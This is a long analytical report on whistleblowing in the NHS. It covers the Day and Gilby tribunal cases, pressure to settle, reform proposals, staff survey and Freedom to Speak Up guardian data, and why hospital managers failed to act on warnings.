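Day was working in intensive care at the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Woolwich one night in January 2014 when two doctors due to cover the medical wards did not come in. He raised concerns about staffing that night and later. The trust accepted that these were protected disclosures, but said an outside investigator had found that the trust had responded correctly and that there was no evidence of a risk to patients.

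He sued the trust and Health Education England, the national body that arranged doctors' training. Trainees move between hospitals, often on one-year contracts, so the body that controls their training can do more lasting damage to a career than the trust that pays them. Health Education England replied that it was not his employer, and at first the tribunals agreed.

The Act defines "worker" more widely for whistleblowing cases, so the term can cover someone whom one organisation supplies to another. Fodder and Lewis, in *Important new decision from Court of Appeal on worker status for whistleblowers*, explain that the court had to decide whether this definition could apply to someone who already had an employer, and how to tell who sets the terms of the work. In 2017 the Court of Appeal ruled that a trainee who works for a trust can also count as a worker of the training body. In May 2018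 the training body, Health Education England, said in *Dr Day Tribunal* that it was "happy to be considered as a second employer". This is the most useful legal result of the three cases, because it protects every junior doctor in a similar position. Settling this question also took up most of the four years before a tribunal heard any evidence about how the trust had treated Day.

The hearing began in October 2018, and the case settled after six days of evidence. Day withdrew his claims, which he had valued at £5.5 million in lost earnings, and neither side sought its legal costs. Both sides agreed a statement saying that he had raised safety concerns in good faith, but also that the tribunal was "likely to find" that nobody had mistreated him for it.

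Day later said that the threat of a huge bill for legal costs had forced him to settle. The trust denied this on its website and in letters to 18 MPs and local officials, and he sued again over those statements. The employment tribunal dismissed the second claim in 2022 (*Dr C Day v Lewisham And Greenwich NHS Trust*). It found that one statement had been to his detriment, but that the trust had made it in response to bad publicity about the lawsuit, not because of his original disclosures.

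The trust handled the evidence poorly. Its communications director deleted emails during the hearing, and a manager's emails from the first case had disappeared when she left. The chief executive testified that there was no note of the board meeting about the settlement, but the trust then produced one. The tribunal had "serious concerns" about all this but thought a fair trial was still possible.

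In *Dr Christopher Day v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the result. The appeal judge found two errors that did not affect the outcome. One was the lower tribunal's view that the Act did not cover statements a trust made after the doctor had left. That correction may help others, since a trust can damage a former employee's reputation long after the contract ends. But more than 11 years after the night shift, no tribunal had ruled on whether anyone punished Day for his original warning.

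### Susan Gilby

Gilby's disclosures were about the behaviour of the trust's chair, Ian Haythornthwaite, rather than about patients. In April 2022 she told Ros Fallon, a non-executive director, that he was undermining and intimidating her and others. The tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed his behaviour endangered the health of staff and breached a legal obligation. It also thought a chief executive's complaint about the chair of a public hospital was plainly of public interest, particularly at a trust already under scrutiny for its treatment of the paediatricians.

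Haythornthwaite and three colleagues worked on a plan to remove Gilby, which they called "Project Countess". The tribunal found that Fallon told Gilby in October 2022 that it was time for her to go, and that she could accept a deal or face a "process". In December the trust excluded her for alleged misconduct, and she resigned three days later. The law treats a resignation as a dismissal if the employer has seriously broken the contract.

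The people behind the plan used safeguards that reformers had built for whistleblowers. Two executives had complained about Gilby through the Freedom to Speak Up scheme. The deputy chair, Ken Gill, hired consultants to "clarify" the complaints but not to find out whether they were true. The tribunal concluded that the trust never meant to investigate the complaints and wanted material to use against Gilby. It also found that Gill hoped to have her declared unfit under the "fit and proper person" test, which an earlier chair at Chester had thought Tony Chambers passed.

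Someone at the trust permanently deleted many of Gilby's emails and documents, including glowing appraisals, after her lawyers had asked it to preserve them. In her case, the missing evidence counted heavily against the trust. The tribunals in both the Day and Gilby cases could draw conclusions from deleted files, but Gilby's tribunal also had surviving messages and notes about the plan, and the trust had alleged gross misconduct without supporting evidence. In Day's case, the bad publicity was a believable alternative explanation.

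In February 2025 the tribunal unanimously found that the trust had dismissed Gilby because of her disclosures, and that both the trust and Haythornthwaite had subjected her to detriments. The trust settled for £1.4 million the following January. The sum covers lost salary, lost pension and personal injury, according to the BMA (2026), the doctors' union that supported her case. Gilby said she had received no meaningful apology.

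### The pressure to settle

Each side in a tribunal normally pays its own costs. A doctor who loses therefore doesn't normally have to pay the trust's legal bill, but even a doctor who wins must still pay for a lawyer. Fewer than half of whistleblowing claimants have one. Suppose a doctor has an even chance of winning £150,000 and a full hearing would cost £80,000. On average the doctor would lose £5,000 by going to the hearing, so even a small settlement offer is worth taking.

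Tribunals can order a party who has behaved unreasonably to pay the other side's costs, but they seldom do. Day and his wife said they feared being ordered to pay about £500,000 and losing their home. The tribunal thought such a large order unlikely. It found that Day's own barrister had first raised settling, and that the trust's barrister had said costs would be an issue if Day lost and the judges found he had been untruthful. It regarded this as an ordinary part of litigation, not a threat. Such a warning can still frighten someone who stands to lose a house, even if it is normal legal practice. When Day asked for his own costs after the second hearing, the tribunal refused, although it had found the trust's conduct unreasonable.

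The people who decide whether a trust fights a case in court do not pay for it themselves. In Gilby's case, the trust refused offers to avoid court, and the total cost to the taxpayer could be around £3 million, according to a BBC report summarised by Patient Safety Learning. Gilby could continue because her union supported her, and Day raised money from the public online. A nurse with neither source of help would probably have had to stop much earlier.

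### What confidentiality clauses can cover

A settlement agreement may require the worker to keep quiet about the sum, the terms and the trust's confidential information. The 1998 Act makes void any term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so a nurse who has signed an agreement can still tell the CQC that her old ward is dangerous. The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* confirms that she can also make a disclosure to a lawyer when seeking legal advice.

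Her position is less certain if she wants to talk to a newspaper. The clause is void only if the disclosure would pass the Act's stricter tests for going public, and she may not find out whether it does until the trust sues her. Many people in her position will keep quiet, even about things they have a right to disclose. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Harassment and the Employment Rights Act 2025* advises employers to remove wording that could seem to restrict protected disclosures, and to explain clearly that workers may still blow the whistle.

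Whistleblowers sometimes want confidentiality themselves. In 2018 Day's barrister asked for it, but the trust refused, saying it wanted to be open about the facts. Both sides were then free to argue publicly about why he had settled, and that dispute led to seven more years of litigation.

### How often claims succeed

MPs and peers who campaign on whistleblowing usually put the success rate at about 4 per cent. That is the share of all whistleblowing claims that win at a hearing, and the total includes the many that workers settle or withdraw. Researchers at the University of Greenwich studied tribunal judgments from 2015 to 2018 and found that about 12 per cent of claims that reached a hearing succeeded. The two figures are compatible if about a third of claims reach a hearing.

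Neither figure is a good estimate of a doctor's chances. The lower one counts a claim as a failure even if it settles for a large sum or the worker abandons it for lack of money. Some claims are also weak. Compensation for whistleblowing is uncapped, so a dismissed employee has a reason to allege it even on thin evidence. The figures cover every kind of employer, and hospitals could be better or worse than average.

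There has also been a very large increase in tribunal claims, according to *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026). Experts disagree about whether this is because protection has improved, companies are worse run, or AI has made complaints quicker to write. If many of the new claims are weak, the success rate could fall without the law becoming less fair.

### What a tribunal leaves undecided

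A tribunal can award compensation and order a trust to take a doctor back, but it cannot close a ward or stop a surgeon from operating, so even a tribunal that decided every case correctly would not make a ward safer. Mattu's tribunal had no power to remove the fifth bed he had complained about, and it ruled more than a decade after his complaint. A doctor can also win without having been right about the danger, or lose despite being right because the trust had another reason for the dismissal.

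Day's second claim shows how much the legal question can differ from the medical one. In 2017 outside reviewers raised concerns about critical care at his hospital, including the number of consultants. The trust said publicly that these were different from the concerns Day had raised in 2014, and he objected. The tribunal had to consider whether publishing that statement harmed Day and why the trust had published it, but it did not have to decide whether the hospital had enough doctors.

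According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, once whistleblowers have spoken, attention should shift from them to finding out whether they are right. A lawsuit instead makes the doctor's conduct, emails and honesty the main subject, and gives the trust a reason to dispute the original warning. Claimants can ask the tribunal to pass their allegations to a regulator, but the regulator decides whether to investigate.

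### The proposals for reform

According to the law firm BDBF, the government began a review of the whistleblowing laws in March 2023. It published the findings more than two years later, as Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025). In *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, the researchers Crotch-Harvey, Harris and colleagues say they spoke to whistleblowers, employers, regulators and judges, ran six focus groups and analysed tribunal data. The government did not verify what the interviewees said.

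In April 2026 a minister promised a consultation for that summer, as Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) records. The consultation opened on 12 October and closes on 8 January 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). It covers how the present law is working and the options for reform. As of December 2026, none of the three main proposals had become law.

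In an open letter, Protect (2025) proposed that every employer should have a duty to investigate concerns raised by staff. Larger employers, such as those with at least 50 staff, would also need formal reporting channels. Protect notes that a European Union directive sets deadlines for employers to follow up reports, and that Australian public officials must investigate all but frivolous or vexatious concerns. In July 2025 a British minister acknowledged that the lack of a duty "sadly enables some employers to ignore a disclosure" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That month peers debated an amendment that would have required ministers to create the duty and widen the test for unfair dismissal (Parallel Parliament, *Employment Rights Bill Debate*, 2025). The government has not adopted it.

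The burden on small firms, the usual objection to a duty to investigate, hardly applies to a hospital. A more serious objection is that the employer would still choose what to investigate. The outside reviews that Chester and West Suffolk commissioned did not examine the doctors' main concern, yet both trusts might have claimed to have met the duty. That claim would have been harder to make for Roylance, who refused to read the anaesthetists' letter, or for the managers at Solihull who called for an audit that nobody carried out.

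Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has campaigned for an Office of the Whistleblower, an independent body that would protect whistleblowers and see that someone deals with their concerns. It could examine the reported danger, which a tribunal does not do. Critics can reply that it would duplicate the work of existing regulators, be expensive, and need experts in everything from heart surgery to banking. Francis had decided against a stronger body even for the NHS alone. Scotland's whistleblowing officer is the best evidence for the proposal, but that office covers one health service, and a body for every workplace in Britain would be much larger.

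**Penalties for people who retaliate.** The trusts paid the compensation in the Mattu and Gilby cases, so the public bore the cost rather than the managers responsible. Campaigners want fines or criminal charges for individuals. The Supreme Court's ruling strengthens their argument because it narrows the claims a dismissed worker can bring against a manager. But causation is already difficult to prove on the balance of probabilities, and a criminal court would have to be sure of it. Penalties might also fail to deter managers who, like some at Birmingham and West Suffolk, do not think they are retaliating.

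Two related measures might apply to some of the same people. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would impose a duty of candour on public officials and make it an offence to mislead the public. Protect (2026) supported the bill but wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers. The planned scheme to bar failed NHS leaders could cover retaliation, depending on how the government defines failure.

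The consultation gives more detail on a different idea, cash rewards from the Serious Fraud Office. *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes* (Hodge, 2026) compares the plan to American schemes that pay people whose information leads to a corporate conviction. *'Moral hazard'* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports a warning from some lawyers that a reward could encourage employees to let a fraud grow before reporting it. The rewards would be for information about economic crime, so a nurse who reported a dangerous surgeon would not qualify.

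## Did the guardian scheme work? The evidence

Francis hoped that guardians would help staff long before anyone needed a tribunal. The scheme could succeed by making staff more willing to report dangers and by making trusts more likely to deal with them. Surveys and case counts provide plenty of evidence about staff's willingness to report. There is much less evidence about how trusts responded, partly because guardians did not have to tell the National Guardian's Office whether anyone had acted on a concern.

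### The NHS Staff Survey

Every autumn the NHS invites all eligible trust employees in England to fill in a questionnaire. About 751,000 of them did so in 2025, a response rate of 49 per cent. Four questions concern speaking up, two about unsafe clinical practice and two about concerns of any kind. The national briefing from the NHS Staff Survey (2026) gives these results:

| Staff who agreed (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
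|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.17 | 72.07 | 71.47 | 71.56 | 71.10 |
| Confident the organisation would address such a concern | 59.52 | 56.75 | 56.86 | 56.82 | 55.49 |
| Feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them | 62.08 | 61.54 | 62.35 | 61.83 | 60.29 |
| Confident the organisation would address it | 49.77 | 48.66 | 50.06 | 49.51 | 47.59 |

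All four figures for 2025 are the lowest in five years. With this many replies, the margin of error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so chance does not explain the fall. The bigger uncertainty is that half of the workforce did not reply, and people who have given up on their managers may not bother to.

Trusts began appointing guardians in numbers from October 2016, and staff survey results improved at first. According to Patient Safety Learning's *National NHS staff survey 2019 results*, the share of staff who would feel secure raising a clinical concern rose from 70.7 per cent in 2018 to 71.7 per cent in 2019, and the share confident that their organisation would address it rose from 57.6 per cent in 2017 to 59.8 per cent in 2019. But by 2025 the share who felt secure was about the same as in 2018 or 2019, and the share confident that their organisation would act was about two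 points lower than in 2017. The survey's organisers have since re-weighted the older results, so differences of a few tenths of a point between those figures and the 2025 ones mean little.

The broader question of whether staff felt safe to speak up about anything was first asked in 2020, and nearly a third did not say they felt safe (National Guardian's Office, 2021). A year later, the share who said they felt safe had fallen by more than three percentage points.

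For several years, the National Guardian's Office and NHS England also published a Freedom to Speak Up Index, which gave each trust a single score based on four survey questions. NHS Providers' *On the Day Briefing* reports that the median score had improved since 2015. The National Guardian's Office's *What does the Staff Survey tell us about speaking up* says in its summary for 2021 that the national score was still rising but the gap between the best and worst organisations was growing. The four questions covered whether staff knew how to report a problem, felt secure and encouraged to do so, and expected fair treatment after an incident. None covered whether the organisation would fix the problem, so a trust could improve its score without acting on the warnings it received.

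### The action gap

*Speaking up in healthcare* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) uses the term "action gap" for the difference between the share of staff who feel safe raising a concern and the share who expect their organisation to act on it. For clinical concerns, the gap was 14.7 points in 2024 and 15.6 in 2025. The office called it "widening" in its final annual report. The gap did widen in the latest year, but it was also 15.6 points in 2021. Between 2021 and 2025, staff lost confidence in speaking up and in the response at about the same rate.

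The survey records what staff expect. Most of those who doubt that their trust would act on a concern may never have raised one, and some who are confident may be wrong. West Suffolk had some of the best survey results in the country just before its executives asked doctors for fingerprints.

Results also vary between staff groups. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS*, 81 per cent of nurses and midwives in the 2024 survey said they would feel secure raising a clinical concern, compared with 73 per cent of consultants. The figure had fallen since 2022 by 2.3 percentage points for consultants and 3.2 for doctors in training. Doctors in these two groups raised most of the concerns in Bristol, Solihull and Chester.

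Ambulance trusts are an exception to the decline. In 2021, 51.4 per cent of their staff felt safe to speak up about anything, the lowest figure for any type of trust. By 2025 this had risen to 54.5 per cent, while the figure for general hospitals had dropped from 60.9 to 59.0. The National Guardian's Office, which had reviewed speaking up in ambulance trusts, credited the sector's continuing improvement work. Ambulance staff also reported much better relations with their immediate managers over the same period, so better line management may explain some of the gain. The sector also had the most room to improve because it started from the lowest point.

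### The guardians' case figures

The number of cases that guardians reported rose more than fivefold in seven years.

| Year | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 |
| April to September 2025 | 18,113 |

Growth seems to have stopped in 2025, since guardians had received 18,163 cases in the same six months of 2024. Some of the earlier growth came from adding guardians. In 2017 there were about 200, all in NHS trusts. By March 2026 trusts had 417, and another 1,100 or so worked in places such as general practices, hospices and private companies. But the number in trusts only doubled, so the added guardians probably don't account for the whole increase in cases.

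In the six months to September 2025, only 17 per cent of cases brought to guardians involved patient safety or the quality of care. *Speaking up remains at pandemic levels* (National Guardian's Office, 2022) reports 18 per cent for 2020/21 and 19.1 per cent for 2021/22. A case can fall under several headings, and the most common in 2025 were inappropriate attitudes and behaviour (41.6 per cent) and workers' own safety or wellbeing (39.2 per cent). Bullying and harassment accounted for 17.7 per cent. Francis proposed guardians after a scandal over patient neglect, but most of their work is about how staff treat one another.

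Disputes between colleagues can also affect patient safety. A nurse who is afraid of a surgeon is less likely to question what he does in theatre, so a guardian who deals with the surgeon's temper may also make patients safer. But about 6,000 reports a year, 17 per cent of the cases, involve patients, and part-time guardians have to find them among many more disputes between colleagues.

The share of anonymous cases fell from 17.7 per cent in 2017 to 10.4 per cent in 2021/22, which suggests that staff had come to trust guardians with their names. By 2025 it had risen again, to 12.2 per cent over a six-month period. There were also many more cases by then, so guardians received about as many anonymous reports in those six months as in the whole of 2021/22.

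People who used the scheme have also become less positive about it. Protect reported that in 2020/21 more than 84 per cent of those who gave feedback said they would speak up again. In the six months to September 2025 the figure was 74.1 per cent. Only 5,304 people answered the question in that period, compared with 18,113 cases, and those with the worst experiences may have left their jobs or lost interest in replying. The office also changed its system for recording cases in April 2025, which could account for part of the difference.

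### How common is detriment?

Guardians recorded detriment in 5 per cent of cases in 2018/19 and 2.6 per cent in the six months to September 2025. Both rates are far below the 63 per cent among Protect's NHS callers, but many people go to a guardian before anyone could have retaliated.

The guardians' own answers suggest a bigger problem. For *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'*, Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) asked 87 guardians whether workers suffered detriment for speaking up, and 59 (68 per cent) said yes. In a 2020 national survey of guardians, only 45 per cent agreed that people in their organisation did not suffer detriment for speaking up.

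These answers and the 5 per cent of cases could both be right, although Jones and colleagues see a notable discrepancy between them. The figures measure different things, since a guardian who has seen a single reprisal can truthfully say that reprisals happen. If 5 per cent of cases involve detriment, the chance that a guardian who handles 22 cases sees at least one reprisal is 1 − 0.95²², which is also 68 per cent.

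The 5 per cent figure is still probably too low, because guardians often lose touch with people after closing a case. One guardian had received feedback from only 33 of 89 people. Detriment can also be hard to identify. One manager cancelled the leave of someone who had spoken up, which looked like punishment until the guardian learned that the person had requested it at the last minute and the ward needed cover. In another case, a deputy manager forced a worker to take time off in a way that broke the trust's policy. The guardian concluded that this was punishment and persuaded the manager to reverse it.

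### How trusts set up the role

The most detailed study of the scheme, by Jones and colleagues, was publicly funded and ran for 27 months from 2018. They reviewed 34 earlier papers on speaking up in healthcare and interviewed the 87 guardians by telephone. They then spent three months at each of six trusts, where they observed about 240 hours of meetings and interviewed 109 people, including chief executives, board members and staff who had gone to a guardian.

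They found that trusts had created very different jobs under the same title. Of the 87 guardians, 44 had one day a week or less for the role, and some had no time set aside. Only 11 did it full time. Fifty-nine combined it with another job, such as nursing, physiotherapy or human resources. Their pay ranged from that of a newly qualified professional to more than £100,000.

Trusts had chosen 54 of the guardians through formal competition and the other 33 informally, often after a senior manager approached the person. One new director of nursing learned on her second day that she was also the guardian. Managers told another guardian to expect one or two concerns a year. Every trust that consulted its staff about the role found that they wanted a full-time guardian from outside, and appointed one.

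About 60 per cent of the guardians thought they could do all or most of the job in the time they had. Many managed this by working unpaid hours or leaving their other duties to colleagues. Some did less, and one did not advertise the role because there was no time to deal with any concerns that might result. Several lacked a private place to meet people, and one decided to resign after standing outside in the rain while a colleague described a concern. Guardians also described sleeplessness and migraines, and most had little psychological support.

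The shortage of time affected what trusts learned from the cases. Some guardians compared concerns with incident reports, complaints and staff turnover to find the wards in trouble, but others could only respond to whoever contacted them. Many boards accepted a count of cases and did not ask for further analysis, which Jones and colleagues call "normalised incuriosity". Differences between trusts depended heavily on whether their leaders were curious about what staff reported.

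Most guardians did not record the ethnicity of the people who came to them, in several cases because the national office did not require it. Francis had found that staff from ethnic minorities faced extra barriers to speaking up. Without ethnicity records, a trust could not tell whether its guardian was reaching these staff.

Jones and colleagues recommended that every guardian have a full-time post, a budget, a private workspace, psychological support and a standard national system for recording concerns. The national office changed its guidance because of the study, according to *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians need more support, study finds*, published by NIHR, which funded the study. The problems seem to have persisted. Almost nine years after the scheme began, research for a master's degree found similar differences in guardians' time, pay and support, according to *Future of F2SU*, a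 consultancy's blog post. In 2025/26 the National Guardian's Office removed 304 guardians from its register because they had left the role or not kept up their training; 1,519 remained. More than a third of the calls to its advice team were from guardians who needed support in the role, often because they had too little time or too little help from their trust's leaders.

The interviews cannot show whether a better-resourced guardian makes a hospital safer. Guardians who agreed to take part may have been more enthusiastic than the rest, and they were describing their own work. Jones and colleagues warn against comparing guardians' effectiveness without accounting for differences in how trusts set up the role.

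### Access to the board

In the 2021 survey of guardians, 83.1 per cent said they had sufficient access to their board, down from 94 per cent the year before, according to HSJ. The National Guardian's Office reported that the proportion who described a positive culture of speaking up in their organisation fell by five percentage points to 62.8 per cent.

Both results came during the pandemic, when boards had less time for everyone. Even so, about one guardian in six did not have enough access to the people who could overrule a medical director or chief executive. Such a guardian can log a concern about an executive but may have nobody inside the trust to take it to.

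### Concerns that led to a change

Some concerns did lead to action. One full-time guardian told Jones and colleagues that unusually many people from one part of the trust had reported similar problems. The guardian analysed the cases and wrote to board members, who intervened. The same guardian noticed that porters reported nothing, and realised that they were missing the emails about the scheme because they had no access to computers. A one-page poster brought in several concerns, and the trust changed the porters' service.

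At another trust, someone told the guardian about a broken shredder, and when the guardian went to check, there were confidential papers lying around the room. A colleague who counted only serious concerns might have dismissed the report. A third guardian, who also worked in organisational learning, checked any sudden complaint from a normally quiet area against other safety data. If there seemed to be a problem, the chief executive and an independent non-executive director led a meeting about the quality of care there.

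Other cases ended less well. In one, senior managers moved a ward manager to a different job after the manager warned them about a shortage of consultants and serious risks to patients. The guardian and a trade union prepared a grievance, and the trust offered an apology and reinstatement. But this took so long that some of the ward's demoralised staff had left, and the guardian doubted that anyone would want to go back. The guardian does not say in their account whether the ward got more consultants.

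These examples show that a guardian can get results when managers are willing to listen, or when the guardian has information the managers lack. They come from guardians' anonymous accounts, so nobody can check them against the trusts' records. None describes a guardian getting a trust to stop a dangerous clinician when its executives objected, which is what the staff at Bristol and Solihull needed.

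### Why cause is hard to establish

The NHS Standard Contract required every trust in England to have a guardian from October 2016, so there are no similar English trusts without guardians to use as a comparison. Introducing guardians in some trusts first would have been the simplest way to test the scheme. A national trend in the survey could be due to guardians or to anything else that happened in those years, including the pandemic, staff shortages and strikes.

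Some of the early improvement began before the guardians started work. The share of staff who received feedback about changes made after a reported error was 54.1 per cent in 2015, according to Patient Safety Learning. NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey 2020* reports 62.7 per cent for 2020, 5.6 points higher than in 2016. About three points of the rise therefore came between 2015 and 2016, when most guardians had barely started.

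The number of cases is just as difficult to interpret. A trust's total depends on how many staff have a concern, how many of those go to the guardian and how many of the reports the guardian records. Suppose 1,000 staff at a trust have a concern and one in ten of them tells the guardian, who receives 100 reports. If the total then rises to 200, twice as many staff may have concerns, or the same number may have concerns but trust the guardian more, so that one in five now reports them.

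Inconsistent recording also makes the number of cases hard to interpret. The national office told guardians to count every person separately, even when several raised the same issue. Most of the guardians Jones and colleagues interviewed did not do this, because they thought it would inflate the figures. One had counted 10 to 12 people with the same concern as a single case. Some left out anything they passed on to human resources. A trust with few cases might therefore have contented staff, frightened staff, or a guardian who works half a day a week and defines a case strictly.

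The scheme is also small, with 38,000 cases in 2024/25, or about one for every 40 NHS employees. Even if guardians solved every problem brought to them, the results of a survey of the whole workforce would change only modestly unless colleagues heard about it.

Comparing trusts would give better evidence than the national totals. Researchers could check whether survey results improved more at trusts that switched to a full-time guardian than at similar trusts that kept the role at a few hours a week. The comparison would not be conclusive, because boards that pay for a full-time guardian are probably more willing to listen in the first place.

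### Willingness to speak and action taken

Staff probably did become somewhat more willing to speak up between 2016 and 2021, and guardians may have contributed. They gave tens of thousands of people a new, confidential way to raise concerns, and some users told their guardian that they would otherwise have left. The survey results suggest that most of the national gain has since disappeared. The scheme has also not reached everyone. In a review published in March 2026, 60.4 per cent of temporary workers felt they had no voice in the NHS. Several guardians told Jones and colleagues that doctors avoided them, and two blamed news coverage of how the authorities had treated Chris Day and another junior doctor, Hadiza Bawa-Garba.

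There is no good evidence that guardians made trusts more likely to act on concerns about patients. One survey result does suggest that trusts got better at responding to problems in general. According to NHS Employers, 73.4 per cent of staff in 2020 agreed that their organisation acted on reported errors to stop them happening again, up 4.7 percentage points since 2016. But most error reports go through a separate system from the guardians, and it is easier for a trust to change a procedure after a mistake than to confront a senior surgeon.

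Staff have also become more positive about their immediate managers but less confident in their organisations. Between 2021 and 2025, the proportion who said their manager took effective action to help with their problems rose from 64.7 to 68.1 per cent, while the proportion who expected their organisation to address a concern fell from 49.8 to 47.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the first question covers everyday problems as well as dangers to patients. But it fits the hospital cases, in which people closest to the patients often took the warning seriously and executives did not.

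In a review of earlier research, Jones and colleagues found that staff felt less safe speaking up when senior leaders visited wards and promised to deal with concerns but then failed to do so. Encouraging people to report problems can therefore backfire if nobody has the time or authority to solve them.

The national office's guidance suggested that guardians could record what action followed each concern and whether the case was still open, but it did not ask them to report either in their quarterly returns. If it had, there would now be several years of figures on how often trusts investigated warnings about patients, how long they took and what they changed.

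## Why managers did not act: the explanations compared

Managers at Bristol, Solihull, Chester and West Suffolk had all heard about a danger and failed to deal with it. Much of the research on hospitals concerns "employee silence", which *Understanding the Link Between Burnout and Sub-Optimal Care* defines as withholding honest views from people who could change things. Silence did harm in these hospitals, but it cannot explain why executives left patients at risk after doctors had warned them.

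*An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* notes that, according to public inquiries, staff often voice concerns but nobody acts until there is a disaster. In 2014 Aled Jones and Daniel Kelly, who later worked on the study of guardians, asked whether failing organisations are silent or deaf. Russell Mannion and Huw Davies argued soon afterwards that whistleblowing and the reactions to it depend on the hospital's wider culture. That is probably true, but "culture" is so broad that it would fit almost any failure, which makes it harder to test than more specific explanations.

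The English cases are a biased sample because they are known for having ended badly. Every hospital, including those whose managers listen, has a reputation to protect and staff who dislike each other, so finding the same factor in all four cases is weak evidence that it caused the inaction. A case where the factor was missing and managers still failed to act is more informative.

| How well each explanation fits | Bristol | Solihull | Chester | West Suffolk |
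|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting reputation and money | Partly | Well | Well | Partly |
| Reading the warning as a quarrel | Poorly | Well | Well | Well |
| Deference between professions | Well | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Filtering of bad news before it reached the board | Well | Well | Partly | Well |
| Real uncertainty | Partly | Partly | Well | Poorly |
| No-blame culture | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Poorly |

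### Reputation and money

Pressure from above can leave NHS boards and managers "more vested in narratives of success" than in being open about problems, according to written evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry. The inquiry's *Training and regulation of managers* quotes evidence from Rob Behrens, the former ombudsman, that staff welfare and culture had taken "second or third place" to productivity, finance and staffing. Thirlwall found that the Chester executives had acted to protect the hospital's reputation. Managers at Solihull reportedly feared that Paterson would sue for his lost private income.

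The former Chester executives deny that they tried to keep the police away. Their lawyers say in the *Written Closing Submission of Senior Management Team* (2025) to the Thirlwall Inquiry that they always meant to involve the police but wanted to rule out other explanations first. Stephen Cross, who handled the trust's legal affairs, had advised them that calling the police would have significant consequences for the hospital and the families it served. Simon Medland, a barrister the trust consulted, recalled concern that a criminal investigation would distress parents who had already begun to grieve, and would do so needlessly if the deaths turned out to be natural.

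Managers would have delayed the call whether they wanted to spare the families or the hospital, so we can't tell from the delay alone which motive mattered more. The trust's other decisions are a slightly better guide. In July 2016 it stopped admitting the most premature babies, and managers who cared only about appearances would probably not have done that. But managers also kept the suspicion about a nurse out of the risk registers. They seem to have accepted some embarrassment about the unit while avoiding the much greater one of a murder investigation.

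Money does little to explain why managers at West Suffolk did not act, since the anaesthetist who injected himself brought in no special income. The executives mainly wanted to spare him the stigma of exclusion. Their later search for the letter-writer damaged the hospital's reputation far more than restricting the anaesthetist's duties for a few days would have. Concern for reputation keeps managers from acting only if they expect the problem to go away.

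### A quarrel between colleagues

A complaint about a colleague usually gives a manager two problems: the alleged danger and the ill feeling between the people involved. Human resources departments have procedures for dealing with ill feeling, and these lead to a definite result, such as an apology. At Solihull, managers worked on the team's behaviour while nobody carried out the audit. Executives at Chester arranged mediation, and those at West Suffolk drew up a list of complaints about Dr C.

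In their submissions to the Thirlwall Inquiry, the executives said this seemed reasonable at the time because an independent chair had upheld Letby's grievance and recommended both the apology and the mediation, and because such outcomes are common in the NHS. They also said that a breakdown in relations between doctors and managers can endanger patients, and Gilby agreed in her evidence. The executives now accept that they should have paused the grievance while they investigated the deaths, because it made staff less willing to raise concerns.

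There is often a real quarrel. People who have been giving the same warning for months tend to be angry, and some write rude emails. But their anger is not evidence of whether patients are in danger, and a manager who settles the quarrel still has to find that out.

This explanation works better for persistent warnings than for early ones. Bolsin avoided confronting Wisheart for years, so there was little open conflict for Roylance to misread. Managers may also fail to deal with conflict when it is the real problem. In *Beyond the Individual*, a study of bullying in New Zealand midwifery, midwives described managers who contained complaints instead of addressing the behaviour. One said managers kept a coordinator with "a huge file of complaints" because she was a good midwife, although they eventually dismissed her.

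### Deference between professions

Managers often leave medical questions to doctors. The clearest English example is Roylance's view that surgery was a matter for surgeons. Nurses may also hesitate to challenge surgeons. *Understanding the Link Between Burnout and Sub-Optimal Care* cites a systematic review which concluded that efforts to get healthcare staff to speak up had largely failed because professional cultures worked against them.

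If deference were the main cause, we would expect executives to have listened most readily to consultants. At Chester, a group of consultants raised suspicions about a nurse, and a chief executive who had trained as a nurse told them to apologise to her. At West Suffolk, several senior anaesthetists could not persuade the medical director, a fellow doctor, to restrict a colleague. *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026) reports that Thirlwall described "a gulf between hospital leadership and clinicians" at Chester, which is close to the opposite of deference.

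Executives tended to believe people they already trusted, whatever their profession. Roylance trusted Wisheart. At Chester, according to Private Eye, the Royal College's reviewers heard that Letby was "enthusiastic, capable and committed" and that her nursing colleagues thought highly of her. A good opinion formed over several years is some evidence, but it is a poor way to detect a hidden danger, because a harmful colleague may also be pleasant and hard-working.

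### Bad news on its way to the board

A warning can lose detail each time somebody passes it on. *Leadership Development* cites research in which most first-line managers did not think their organisations encouraged employees to speak openly, so the people expected to carry bad news upwards may be as nervous as the staff who bring it to them. Some bad news circulates as gossip instead. *Why Talking Is Not Cheap* treats gossip as a source of "soft intelligence" that hospitals lose if they dismiss it. At Bristol, rumours reached a satirical magazine, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of its articles.

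Executives can also change a warning's meaning without concealing it. The BBC reported that Peter Skelton, a barrister at the Thirlwall hearings, questioned Harvey about a January 2017 meeting on a review's findings. Skelton put it to him that Chambers had repeatedly dismissed the consultants' concerns as "unsubstantive", although the review had not ruled them out. Anyone who relied on that description would have thought experts had investigated the suspicion and found nothing.

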